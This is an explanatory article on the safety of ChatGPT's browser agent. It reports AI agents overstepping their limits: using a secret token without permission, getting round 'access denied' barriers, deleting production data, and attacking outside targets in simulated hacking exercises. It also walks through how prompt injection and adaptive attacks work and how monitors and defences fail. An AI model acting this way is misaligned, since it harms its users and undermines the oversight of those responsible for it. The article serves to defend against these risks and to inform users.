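Google's other main defence is the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. It receives the user's goal and a description of the action but not the text of the page, so instructions hidden in a review can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, the agent has to plan again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. Google Cloud later described the critic as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

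The critic combines the two kinds of defence. Its isolation from page text is structural, but its verdict is a model's judgement and can be wrong. It would probably approve an instruction to open old emails from the mill. Google says the critic receives "metadata" but doesn't list what that includes, so it's unclear whether the critic would see the wording of an outgoing message.

Chrome also has a fixed rule that web addresses written by the model must be known and public, which blocks the simplest way of hiding private data in an address. Chrome is designed to ask the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, or takes a step such as a purchase. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for showing serious breaches of these boundaries. However, Parker gives no attack success rates, so outsiders can't compare the design's results with those of Anthropic's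 or OpenAI's designs.

### CaMeL and the Agents Rule of Two

Google says CaMeL partly inspired the critic. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presented this research prototype in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL goes further than Chrome by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the task.

Suppose the baker asks an agent to send the mill's latest invoice to her accountant. In CaMeL, the work would go like this:

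1. A planning model reads only her request. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email.
2. A second model reads the emails and extracts the items that the program needs. It cannot use any tools, so an instruction in an email can't make it send or delete anything.
3. The software that runs the program records where each item came from and who may see it.
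4. Before the program sends the email, the software checks those records against fixed rules. If the accountant's address came from a stranger's message, it can block the email or ask the baker.

The fourth step is necessary because an attacker might corrupt a detail of the plan without changing its steps. For example, a message that reads "our accountant has a new address" could redirect the invoice. Willison's earlier "dual LLM" proposal, which also separated a planning model from a reading model, didn't fully solve this problem.

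CaMeL's guarantees depend on its rules being right, and they cover actions but not the accuracy of answers. If a planted review leads the reading model to report that the mill is about to close, the baker may still receive that report.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule for developers, not a piece of software. It describes three properties that an agent can have:

- It processes content that an attacker could have written.
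- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent should have at most two of three capabilities in one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three, Meta calls for human supervision or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful actions that send no data out, such as an order for forty extra sacks of flour.

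Developers can follow the rule by splitting a task. The baker could have one session, with no access to her accounts, summarise the reviews and a second compare the supplier's invoices. But if she pastes the first session's summary into the second, some of the attacker's text may go with it, and the second session would then contain untrusted content.

Willison objected that an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. An agent without access to private data can do damage if it reads hostile text and can change things. Meta's rule is therefore better understood as a way to reduce the worst outcomes than as a test of whether an agent is safe.

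### Which defences the ChatGPT extension has

OpenAI has documented some of these defences for the extension or the models that run it. The table may be incomplete, since a company has reasons not to reveal all its defences to attackers.

| Defence | What OpenAI has documented |
|---|---|
| Training against planted instructions | Yes, for the GPT-6 models |
| A classifier that scans pages in the user's Chrome | Not described for the extension |
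| Monitoring of the agent's conduct | Yes, when Astra is using tools |
| Limits on sites | Approvals by host, but no separate limit for each task and no read-only option |
| A separate model that checks every action against the user's goal | Not described; auto-review decides some browser permission requests in Enterprise workspaces |
| Separation of planning from untrusted text, as in CaMeL | Not described |
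| The Agents Rule of Two | Not adopted, though action confirmations provide some of the supervision it requires |

Auto-review resembles Google's critic, but it can answer a permission request in the user's place, whereas Google's critic checks actions in addition to asking the user about important ones. OpenAI designed the monitoring of Astra to detect misaligned behaviour by the model, so it may catch an agent that is following an attacker. OpenAI gives no figure for how often it does.

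The extension therefore relies mainly on the model's training and on the user's answers to permission questions. Site approvals are the most important structural defence, but they no longer help once the baker has approved both her email and the review site.

### The dispute over falling attack rates

Anthropic writes that its defences "give us the confidence" to offer Claude in Chrome on every paid plan, and it tells users in its safety guidance that attacks on its configuration with Opus 4.8 succeed less than 0.08% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* interpreted the next model's results even more favourably. OpenAI is more modest, comparing prompt injection to scams aimed at people, which nobody expects to eliminate. Its stated goal is to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly.

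The comparison with scams is partly persuasive. The baker might fall for a fake invoice too, and banks and email providers stay in business despite steady fraud. If an agent obeys one hostile page in a thousand, and asking for confirmation stops some of the resulting actions, she might reasonably accept the risk to save time.

Critics reply that such rates only measure how well defences stop older attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made this case in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, they tailored attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. As the title suggests,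 attackers have the advantage of seeing a defence before choosing how to attack it.

Those defences came mainly from research papers, but Anthropic's own September tests make it less likely that a large company's product would resist attacks better. Gray Swan had built an automated attacker called Shade, which made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions attacked the same models in the same scenarios.

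| Claude Opus 5, with extended thinking | Earlier Shade attacker | Stronger Shade attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Success without probes | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Success with probes | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Scenarios with at least one success, with probes | 11 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

A better attacker raised the attack success rate from under 3% to over 90% without changing the model. This is the most important result in the dispute because it comes from a developer with good reason to point to its low rates. Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues and warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

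Anthropic fairly calls the test a "highly permissive threat model". Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, while a criminal doesn't know what the baker will ask or which tabs she has open, and risks detection with each attempt. The probes still blocked most attempts in the test. The test concerned coding, and attacks may work differently on web pages. In a separate computer-use test with 14 scenarios, a Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in only 0.18% of attempts.

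Prompt injections succeed more often when attackers can try repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate for a hundred would have been over 99%, so some scenarios evidently resisted every attempt while others gave way quickly. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% within 200, and safeguards reduced the latter figure only to 57.1%.

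A criminal who sends the baker two hundred strange emails will probably attract attention. He can avoid that by testing them on his own account first, though OpenAI might notice. The low rates are therefore much more reassuring about attackers who copy known tricks and post them widely than about someone prepared to spend weeks on a single text that thousands of customers will read.

Those who favour structural limits conclude that only such limits can guarantee security. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts regard the risk as "a feature not a bug", since an agent is useful because it acts on what it reads. OpenAI conceded part of the argument in December 2025, when it wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging" and that the problem is unlikely ever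 to be fully solved.

Structural limits caused a fairly small loss of capability in tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, although the usual objection is that they take away much of what people want from an agent. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of jobs such as handling email and bank payments, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. But agents in AgentDojo call ready-made functions with predictable results. On an unfamiliar website, an agent often has to read the page before it can choose which button to press, and CaMeL's planning model isn't allowed to read it. Adding firm protection to an existing product may also require removing a lot from it. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, cuts off live browsing and several other features.

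How much a limit reduces ChatGPT's usefulness depends on the task. When the baker reorders flour, ChatGPT needs only the supplier's site, so blocking her other sites would not get in the way. When she asks whether to renew the contract, it has to combine her email, the supplier's prices and strangers' opinions, so strictly separating them would. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for not building CaMeL into a general browser agent. It is harder to see why the extension has no per-task limit on sites, since Google designed one for Chrome ten months before the October update.

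Users can impose a rough version of that limit themselves. In December 2025, OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out for tasks that didn't require their accounts. The Chrome extension works in the user's own signed-in browser, so the nearest equivalent is to use the cloud browser or the desktop app's built-in browser for such tasks, without logging in to anything there. If the baker had the reviews summarised that way, the agent would have no access to the baker's email even if it followed the planted instruction.

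## Mistakes the agent makes without an attacker

ChatGPT can also harm the baker when the pages it reads contain no hostile text. An unintended action is one that the user did not ask for and would not have approved, taken when no hostile text is involved. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, use a narrower definition that excludes simple slips, such as accidentally clicking Delete instead of Save. They expect slips to become rarer as models become more capable, whereas a model that misjudges what the user wants may need different training. That distinction matters to developers, but the definition here includes slips because the baker loses the file either way.

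### Four kinds of unintended action

The agent may understand a request but misread the page, for example by confusing two similar entries. Suppose the baker asks Work to send Anna at the mill a note about a disputed invoice. The baker's address book has two Annas, and the agent picks the wrong one, a café owner who buys bread from the baker.

ChatGPT may also misread the request. Suppose a user at a bakery writes "cancel Friday's delivery", meaning this week's flour, and ChatGPT cancels the standing order for every Friday. Her words fit both readings, but anyone who knew that a bakery needs flour each week would have understood her.

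Sometimes the agent understands the request but goes beyond it to finish the task. For example, the supplier's site might reject her order because she has reached her credit limit, and ChatGPT might apply for a higher limit so that the order can go through. OpenAI reports a similar case from its simulations of GPT-6 Astra. An engineer asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although the engineer had not explicitly permitted it to extract the token.

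Finally, the agent may carry out a request that the user would have dropped if she had seen the page. The baker asks ChatGPT to repeat last month's flour order. The price has risen by half since then, and ChatGPT places the order even though the page shows the new price. This case fits the definition less neatly than the others because she did ask for the order, but she would not have approved it at that price. This kind of mistake is also the hardest to detect from outside, because the agent did what it was told.

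Developers face a trade-off with the third kind, since users also complain about agents that give up. In February 2026, OpenAI reduced the "laziness" of the agent in Atlas, its browser at the time, making it more persistent on tedious jobs such as going through hundreds of emails, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. A more persistent agent may also continue past an obstacle that should have stopped it.

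### Tests with harmless instructions

Researchers began to measure these failures systematically in 2025, when Shayegani, Hines and colleagues built BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, for their paper *Just Do It!?*. Some tasks looked harmless until the agent opened a file, some left out important details, and others were contradictory or impossible. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name without reading either, and the script they ran deleted all the files. In another, the agent shares meeting notes with colleagues and overlooks the private remarks in them.

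Across nine models, the agents showed an intention to press on regardless in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried it out in 41.3%. GPT-5 did so in 45.5% and Claude Opus 4 in 38.9%. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the rates don't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. They scored the runs with an AI judge, following OS-Harm, another 2025 benchmark. Its designers had found that fixed rules miss many of the ways an agent can cause harm. All nine models are now old, but developers still test for the same kinds of failure.

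Jones and colleagues automated the search for harmless requests that go wrong. They started with 66 ordinary computer tasks. For each task, an AI model proposed a harm that might plausibly occur and slightly reworded the request to make that harm more likely. An agent then carried out the request on a virtual computer. If the agent did nothing harmful, the first model reviewed the run and reworded the request again, up to ten times. Other models checked that each version still read like something a well-meaning user might write.

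This produced 361 starting points. On those involving several applications, the search led Claude Haiku 4.5 into harmful behaviour in up to 60.8% of cases and Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, in 67.8%. These figures cover only tasks that had caused no harm in five runs with the original wording. In a smaller sample without that filter, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 86.7%. People checked a sample of the harms the automatic judge had reported and confirmed about four in five.

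These percentages don't measure how often Work will fail the baker. Most of the harmful wordings turned up only after the search had revised its first attempt, and a user doesn't keep rewriting a request until it causes damage. The study does establish that dangerous wordings are similar to ordinary ones. For example, vague requests to clean something up led agents to delete too much. If the baker asks ChatGPT to "clear out the old supplier emails", she might lose the one containing her contract.

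The same wordings often worked on agents other than the one they were written for. The researchers tried 117 of them on Operator, three times each, and 48.7% led to something unsafe at least once. The weakness therefore seems fairly general, although newer models have since replaced all of these.

### OpenAI's workplace tests

The most relevant figures for current models come from tests that OpenAI originally designed for ChatGPT Work. The agent uses realistic email, messaging, sales and web applications, where ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions can cause mistakes. Every task can be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user. The policy is on by default for users.

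| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent to the wrong place | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

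The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but lowered Astra's by only about an eighth. Astra was already avoiding most of the mistakes that asking the user would have prevented. Its remaining failures are harder to prevent this way, perhaps because the model didn't recognise that it needed to ask. The clearest example is disclosing private data, where the policy made no visible difference to Astra. It is easier to recognise a payment button than to notice that a spreadsheet attached to a routine email has one column the recipient shouldn't see.

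OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday tasks is probably well below 3%. On a separate internal benchmark of hard business scenarios, OpenAI reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol. This also suggests that Astra makes fewer mistakes than Sol, but OpenAI used the benchmark during Astra's training and doesn't give the underlying rates.

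Astra is less reliable when it meets a barrier on the page. Another test used barriers that a model should respect, such as an "access denied" message or a content restriction. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that most of the situations were low-stakes and that the test left out safeguards that might have stopped the workaround. Even so, 19% is a lot for an agent that works inside someone's accounts, where such a barrier may be the only sign that the owner didn't want the agent to take that step.

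The agent oversteps more often in long conversations. OpenAI tested Astra for dots, its always-on agents, to see whether it kept to the limits of each task over several tasks in a row when the user didn't spell out every change. The tests flagged moderate overstepping in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. In some samples, Astra carried information from one task into an unrelated one or edited a shared document. OpenAI found no severe breach, but it says this kind of overstepping can also happen in ordinary Codex sessions. The baker would do well to start a new chat when she moves from supplier invoices to customer complaints.

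### How often the models ask first

OpenAI has also scored its models on whether they ask before consequential actions. Tabbit's summary of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions, 0.99 on high-risk communications and 0.93 on other confirmations. If these are shares of cases handled correctly, Sol got about one in fifty financial transactions and one in fourteen other confirmations wrong.

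The lower score covers the steps that are hardest to classify, which may also be those a user is least prepared for. In the workplace tests, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases even with the confirmation policy, a good deal worse than one would expect from a score of 0.98. The two tests probably measure different things, since an agent can be very good at asking before an obvious purchase and still spend money without permission when the page disguises what a button does or it is unclear what the user has allowed.

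Specialists can disagree about where a consequential step begins. In one of OpenAI's tests, a monitoring model judged whether an agent had acted without consent. It made two errors, partly because it was unclear whether saving a draft or clicking a button marked "Compare" counted as the step that needed approval.

For Astra, OpenAI's workplace results are more informative than any single confirmation score. OpenAI says the model fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome and waits for the user on consequential decisions. This is sensible, but it relies on the model noticing that something is unclear. If ChatGPT is sure it has the right Anna, it won't ask the baker which one she meant. It should still ask before it sends the message, which gives her a chance to read the address.

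### Losses outside the laboratory

Public accounts of agents harming their own users are still few, and the best-known involve other OpenAI products or coding work. In February 2025 a Washington Post columnist asked Operator only to find cheap eggs for delivery, but it bought a dozen for about $31. The sum was small, but the agent spent real money without first asking him, which it was supposed to do.

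Hyrax's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Deleting Production Data* (2026), a company blog post from July, reports more serious cases. Soon after its launch in ChatGPT Work, Sol wiped a production database, which a live service depends on. It also nearly emptied the home directory on a developer's Mac, the folder that holds a user's personal files. No confirmation prompt appeared in either case. This is one company's account, so the details deserve some caution.

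If the developers had given the agent full access to their computers, it would not have needed to ask for permission. But a person who grants full access for a coding job hasn't asked the agent to delete unrelated files. Commands that delete files usually bypass the computer's recycle bin, so recovering the files depends on backups. Deletions are easier to undo when Work stays in a browser tab, because many services keep deleted items for a while.

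According to Hyrax, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published two weeks before the launch, had already described this type of failure based on three internal incidents. OpenAI rated the incidents severity 3, the level for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

OpenAI later estimated how common severity-3 behaviour is by replaying 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged Astra at that level or above in 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600, and Sol in 73, or about one in 740. These tasks hadn't been chosen to cause trouble, so the rates reflect everyday use better than the workplace tests do. However, the tasks came from engineers at an AI company, and an automatic monitor decided what to count. When handling a bakery's email, the agent might make fewer disastrous mistakes but misdirect more emails,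 which would mostly rate below severity 3.

### OpenAI's monitoring for misread instructions

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it introduced what it calls misalignment monitoring for customers' conversations. An automatic system checks the conversation, the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes as it works) for signs that the agent has misunderstood the user in a serious matter. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* gives accessing or transferring sensitive data and making destructive changes as examples.

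Suppose the baker asks ChatGPT to tidy her mailbox, and it starts deleting whole folders of email. If the monitor flags this as a potentially serious problem, it can pause the chat. She then opens "Review findings", reads the explanation and compares it with what she wanted. If ChatGPT was doing what she wanted, she can let it continue, and the monitor stays on. If she can't tell, OpenAI advises her to leave the task stopped. In some cases, such as on a phone, the chat ends without a detailed explanation and she can't resume it.

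The monitor works alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so the agent may have deleted several folders before the monitor pauses the chat. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that a stop does not undo earlier actions. It also says the system can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. The monitor is therefore most useful against a mistake that unfolds over many steps. It can do little about a single email to the wrong Anna, because that mistake is complete as soon as the email is sent and may not look serious enough to flag.

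Astra's reasoning is also a poorer source of evidence than Sol's. In OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote shorter chains of thought and more often left out what a monitor would need. A monitor that saw everything, including the actions, also did worse with Astra in most comparisons, but one that saw only the actions did better. OpenAI says highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough on their own, so the baker's deleted folders would probably stand out even if Astra didn't mention them in its reasoning.

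Many Work users may not have this protection. OpenAI's help page describes it as applying to Astra models, but Work also runs on others. As of late October, the default settings gave some Plus and Pro users GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September, it said they had the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, which came out before the new monitoring. Users on cheaper models may be the least likely to have a monitor, even though they need it most because those models tend to make more mistakes.

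### Forty steps at 99.5% reliability

Small error rates add up over the steps of a browser task. If each step is 99.5% reliable and errors are independent, a 40-step task has a 0.995⁴⁰, or about 82%, chance of finishing without an error. Roughly one such task in five or six would contain at least one mistake.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that was 99.2% reliable per step would complete a similar share of 40-step tasks, about 73%. The comparison is rough, because benchmark tasks vary in length and real errors aren't independent. An agent often notices that it opened the wrong menu and goes back, but if it starts in the wrong account, every later step is wrong too.

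The number of errors matters less than which actions they affect. Suppose the baker asks Work to find her overdue customer invoices and email the list to her bookkeeper. If ChatGPT sets the date filter to last year, she notices that the list looks odd and spends a minute fixing it. But if it sends the correct list to one of the customers, that customer learns who else owes her money. Gmail lets her take back a message for at most 30 seconds after it is sent.

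Suppose an error in any of the first 39 steps takes her one minute to fix, and a misdirected email at the last step takes ten hours of repairing relations. If each step has a 0.5% chance of error, the expected loss is 39 × 0.005 × 1, or about 0.2 minutes, for the first 39 steps and 0.005 × 600, or 3 minutes, for the last. The last step therefore accounts for about 94% of the total.

Now suppose ChatGPT shows her the recipient before it sends the email, and she catches nine in ten wrong addresses. The chance of an error-free task rises only from 81.8% to 82.2%, but her expected loss falls from 3.2 minutes to 0.5. If a company advertises only a task success rate, that figure would barely reflect the improvement.

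The two kinds of error can also combine. If she asks ChatGPT to send reminders to everyone on the overdue list, a wrong filter can do more than waste a minute. ChatGPT may write and address every email correctly and still demand money from customers who have paid. To catch this at the confirmation, she would need to see each recipient and the invoice each reminder concerns, not just "Send 12 messages?"

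### "Stop before submitting" as a safeguard

OpenAI's example prompt for a registration form ends with an instruction to stop before submitting. The calculation suggests why this is good advice. The agent does the tedious steps, where errors do little harm, and the user submits the form, which is hard to reverse. This takes the user one click, and the instruction gives the agent a definite stopping point, unlike a general request to be careful.

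Explicit limits seem to work well on current models. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access. When the rules didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the rules more clearly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The exercises are very different from filling in a registration form, and Astra often suspected a simulation, but the drop is large.

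The safeguard works best on a form with a single, clearly marked final step, which many websites lack. A booking site may reserve a table when the user presses "Next", and an account page may save a new address as soon as the cursor leaves the box. The instruction also doesn't cover what ChatGPT does on the way to the form, such as deleting a duplicate file or accepting a site's terms. For such jobs, the baker needs to name the other steps she wants to do herself.

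She also has to check the completed form, which is harder than filling in an empty one. In one BLIND-ACT task, an agent assumed the user's citizenship and a disability to reduce a tax bill. Such an entry looks like any other answer on the form. The baker would probably notice a wrong name, but she might miss a ticked box that commits her to a two-year contract. A better instruction would be "stop before submitting, and list every answer you guessed or took from somewhere other than my brief". ChatGPT may leave some answers off that list, particularly assumptions it didn't identify as assumptions, but she would know where to look first.

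## Whether pressing "allow" is informed consent

When the baker presses "allow" for her webmail host, she gives ChatGPT a technical permission that changes what the software will do. The permission works the same way if her teenage son presses the button while she is out of the room. Consent, by contrast, is an agreement that makes someone else's act acceptable to the person who gives it. A homeowner who leaves the front door unlocked has made it possible for anyone to walk in, but has consented only to invited guests coming in.

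Once a user approves a website, ChatGPT may be able to do many things there that she never agreed to. How much she has agreed to depends on what consent requires and on what people do when a permission prompt appears.

### What valid consent requires

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguish two senses of informed consent. In the first, a patient autonomously authorises a procedure, which means that she intends to authorise it, substantially understands what it involves, and makes the decision free of anyone else's control. In the second, consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a form, which a patient can give without understanding the form. Pressing "allow" satisfies the software's rules, so the dispute is about whether the user has also authorised anything in the first sense.

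European data protection law sets similar conditions. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes. Article 7 lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires withdrawing it to be as easy as giving it. These articles don't settle whether ChatGPT's permission questions are lawful, because the regulation covers personal data, not actions such as ordering flour, and a company may have other legal grounds for using data, such as carrying out a contract. They are still a reasonable standard for a button people press to agree to something.

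| Condition | What it requires | How a site approval compares |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The person receives the facts that matter to the decision | The question identifies the site, but OpenAI explains most of the risks in its help pages |
| Understanding | She takes those facts in | OpenAI has published no measurements |
| Free choice | She can refuse without serious cost | Usually met, since she can do the task herself |
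| Specificity | Her agreement covers an identified act or purpose | It covers a host, either temporarily or indefinitely |
| Withdrawal | She can end it as easily as she gave it | Allowing takes a click; ending a lasting approval takes a trip through the settings |

The baker has a free choice because she runs the business, but an employee is less free to decline if their manager expects twice as many invoices a day now that the team has ChatGPT. People often describe this kind of pressure in interviews and surveys about coding agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver.

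ChatGPT makes permission easier to withdraw than at least one competitor did, because a user can take a site off the list of allowed sites. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June. After giving Claude Cowork permission to read or delete files in a folder, they found no way to revoke it for that session within the app.

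### The argument against site approvals

The case that a site approval falls short of consent goes like this:

1. A person consents to an act only if she could roughly foresee it, agreed to it for some purpose, and gave the request some attention.
2. A user who approves a site can't foresee what ChatGPT will do there.
3. Her approval covers a host and not a purpose.
4. Users who get many permission questions stop reading them.
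5. Therefore, approving a site is not consent to what ChatGPT does on it.

Since consent needs foresight, purpose and attention together, the lack of any one of them would be enough for the conclusion.

Informed consent can't require foreseeing every detail, since patients don't foresee every stitch of an operation. If the baker asks ChatGPT to reorder flour and allows the supplier's site, she can foresee that it will open her account page and prepare an order, but not that it will apply for a higher credit limit if the site rejects the order. She can foresee much less with a lasting approval, because it also covers tasks she hasn't thought of yet and models that OpenAI hasn't released. The claim about foresight is therefore true of lasting approvals and unusual steps, but false of the ordinary steps in a task she has just set.

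Even a user who sees the exact step may lack the information to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may lie outside the action. Suppose ChatGPT asks the baker for permission to send her accountant a spreadsheet. The address is correct and she recognises the file name, but ten minutes earlier ChatGPT copied a customer's complaint into the second sheet, and the permission request doesn't show this.

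The lack of a stated purpose matters because people consent to an act as it is described to them. Anna Mohr agreed to an operation on her right ear, but while she was under anaesthetic, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one. In 1905 the Supreme Court of Minnesota treated this as a battery, although he had operated skilfully. Similarly, a baker who lets ChatGPT into her mailbox to check for a reply from the mill has not agreed to a new forwarding rule, even if the software lets ChatGPT create one.

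A defender of site approvals can answer that the conversation supplies the purpose, since the baker pressed "allow" because of a request she had typed a minute earlier. That seems right for an approval that lasts one turn, because the request and the click together are specific enough. But the site approval itself doesn't hold ChatGPT to that purpose, so she relies on the model and any later checks to do so. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes the same point about coding agents, which can stay within their permissions and still exceed the task. And if she chose "always allow" in June, no particular request supplies a purpose for what ChatGPT does in December.

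The argument therefore doesn't fully support its conclusion. Approving a site can be consent to the ordinary steps of the task that prompted the approval. But the permission covers much more than the user consented to, and a lasting approval covers even more.

### Delegation to a person and to ChatGPT

People often validly delegate open-ended work. The baker could hire an assistant, give him access to her mailbox and tell him to deal with the suppliers. She wouldn't foresee each email, but few people would say he wrote them without her consent. Similarly, the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, generally allows an agent to do what the principal asked and to take incidental steps he reasonably believes the principal wants.

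This is a good reply to the view that consent requires approval of each act, since the baker can consent to someone else using his judgement on her behalf. But she needs to know something about that judgement. She can interview a human assistant, call his last employer and watch him handle small jobs for a month. He owes her loyalty and care, and she can dismiss or sue him.

She should also try ChatGPT on small jobs, but what she learns may not last, because OpenAI can replace the model next month. She also won't learn from a month of good work how ChatGPT responds to a planted instruction, unless it happens to encounter one. A permission prompt that shows only a website's name doesn't help her with any of this.

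Even a fully informed user doesn't consent to everything that can follow from delegating a task. Someone who lends her house keys to a friend accepts the risk that he might lose them, but she doesn't consent to a burglary by whoever finds them. Similarly, if a planted review leads ChatGPT to forward the baker's correspondence, she hasn't consented to the theft, even if she had read every warning about prompt injection.

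Whether pressing "allow" is informed consent affects who should be held responsible for any damage the agent causes. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), from the research institute Data & Society, criticises OpenAI for telling users of an earlier agent that "you're always in control", because it sees this as making the user the responsible party. A company overstates the user's consent if it treats one click as agreement to everything that follows.

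The other main reply is that action confirmations make consent specific when it matters. If ChatGPT shows the baker an email's recipient and text, and she reads both and confirms, she has consented to that email about as fully as if she had written it, even if her earlier site approval was vague. This reply is the better of the two, but it works only if ChatGPT asks for confirmation at the right steps and she reads the request.

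### How people treat permission questions

Long before AI agents, researchers had evidence that many users pay little attention to permission requests. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know that permissions existed. However, one in five laboratory participants could describe in detail a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

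Android then showed a list of permissions before installation, and users had to accept all of them or cancel. Chrome does much the same when someone installs the ChatGPT extension, so the study applies best to that screen. ChatGPT's own questions appear during a task and concern one site, which gives the user more reason to read them.

The largest recent figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These users may still be reading the requests, since most are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of requests should be approved, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%.

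In a more informative experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is the best available evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to accept permission requests without reading them once they become frequent.

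The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the baker does. A shell command is also harder to read than "Send this email to Anna?" And Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most of these questions with an automatic check. But 13.6% is so low that these factors would need to have a large effect to explain it.

Many users avoid permission questions. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported using "Always Allow" just to dismiss the question, and only three read such questions carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of them, and in 31 the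 approval question showed a command but not its effect on the files.

People seem to do better when asked a few questions in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

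The 34 people in that group also drew sensible distinctions. Thirty let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling. Some of what the study counts as overreach may therefore have been welcome, and a person who reads an unexpected suggestion and accepts it has consented to it. But the session took about 11 minutes and involved no real money, so it can't show how the same people would answer in their third month of using the agent.

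Attacks are harder to notice. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2026) had 303 people each do three of nine realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, an email assistant leaked private information in a reply and then deleted the evidence.

| Warning that participants received | Share who noticed anything unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
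| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work at a suspicious output | 25.0% |

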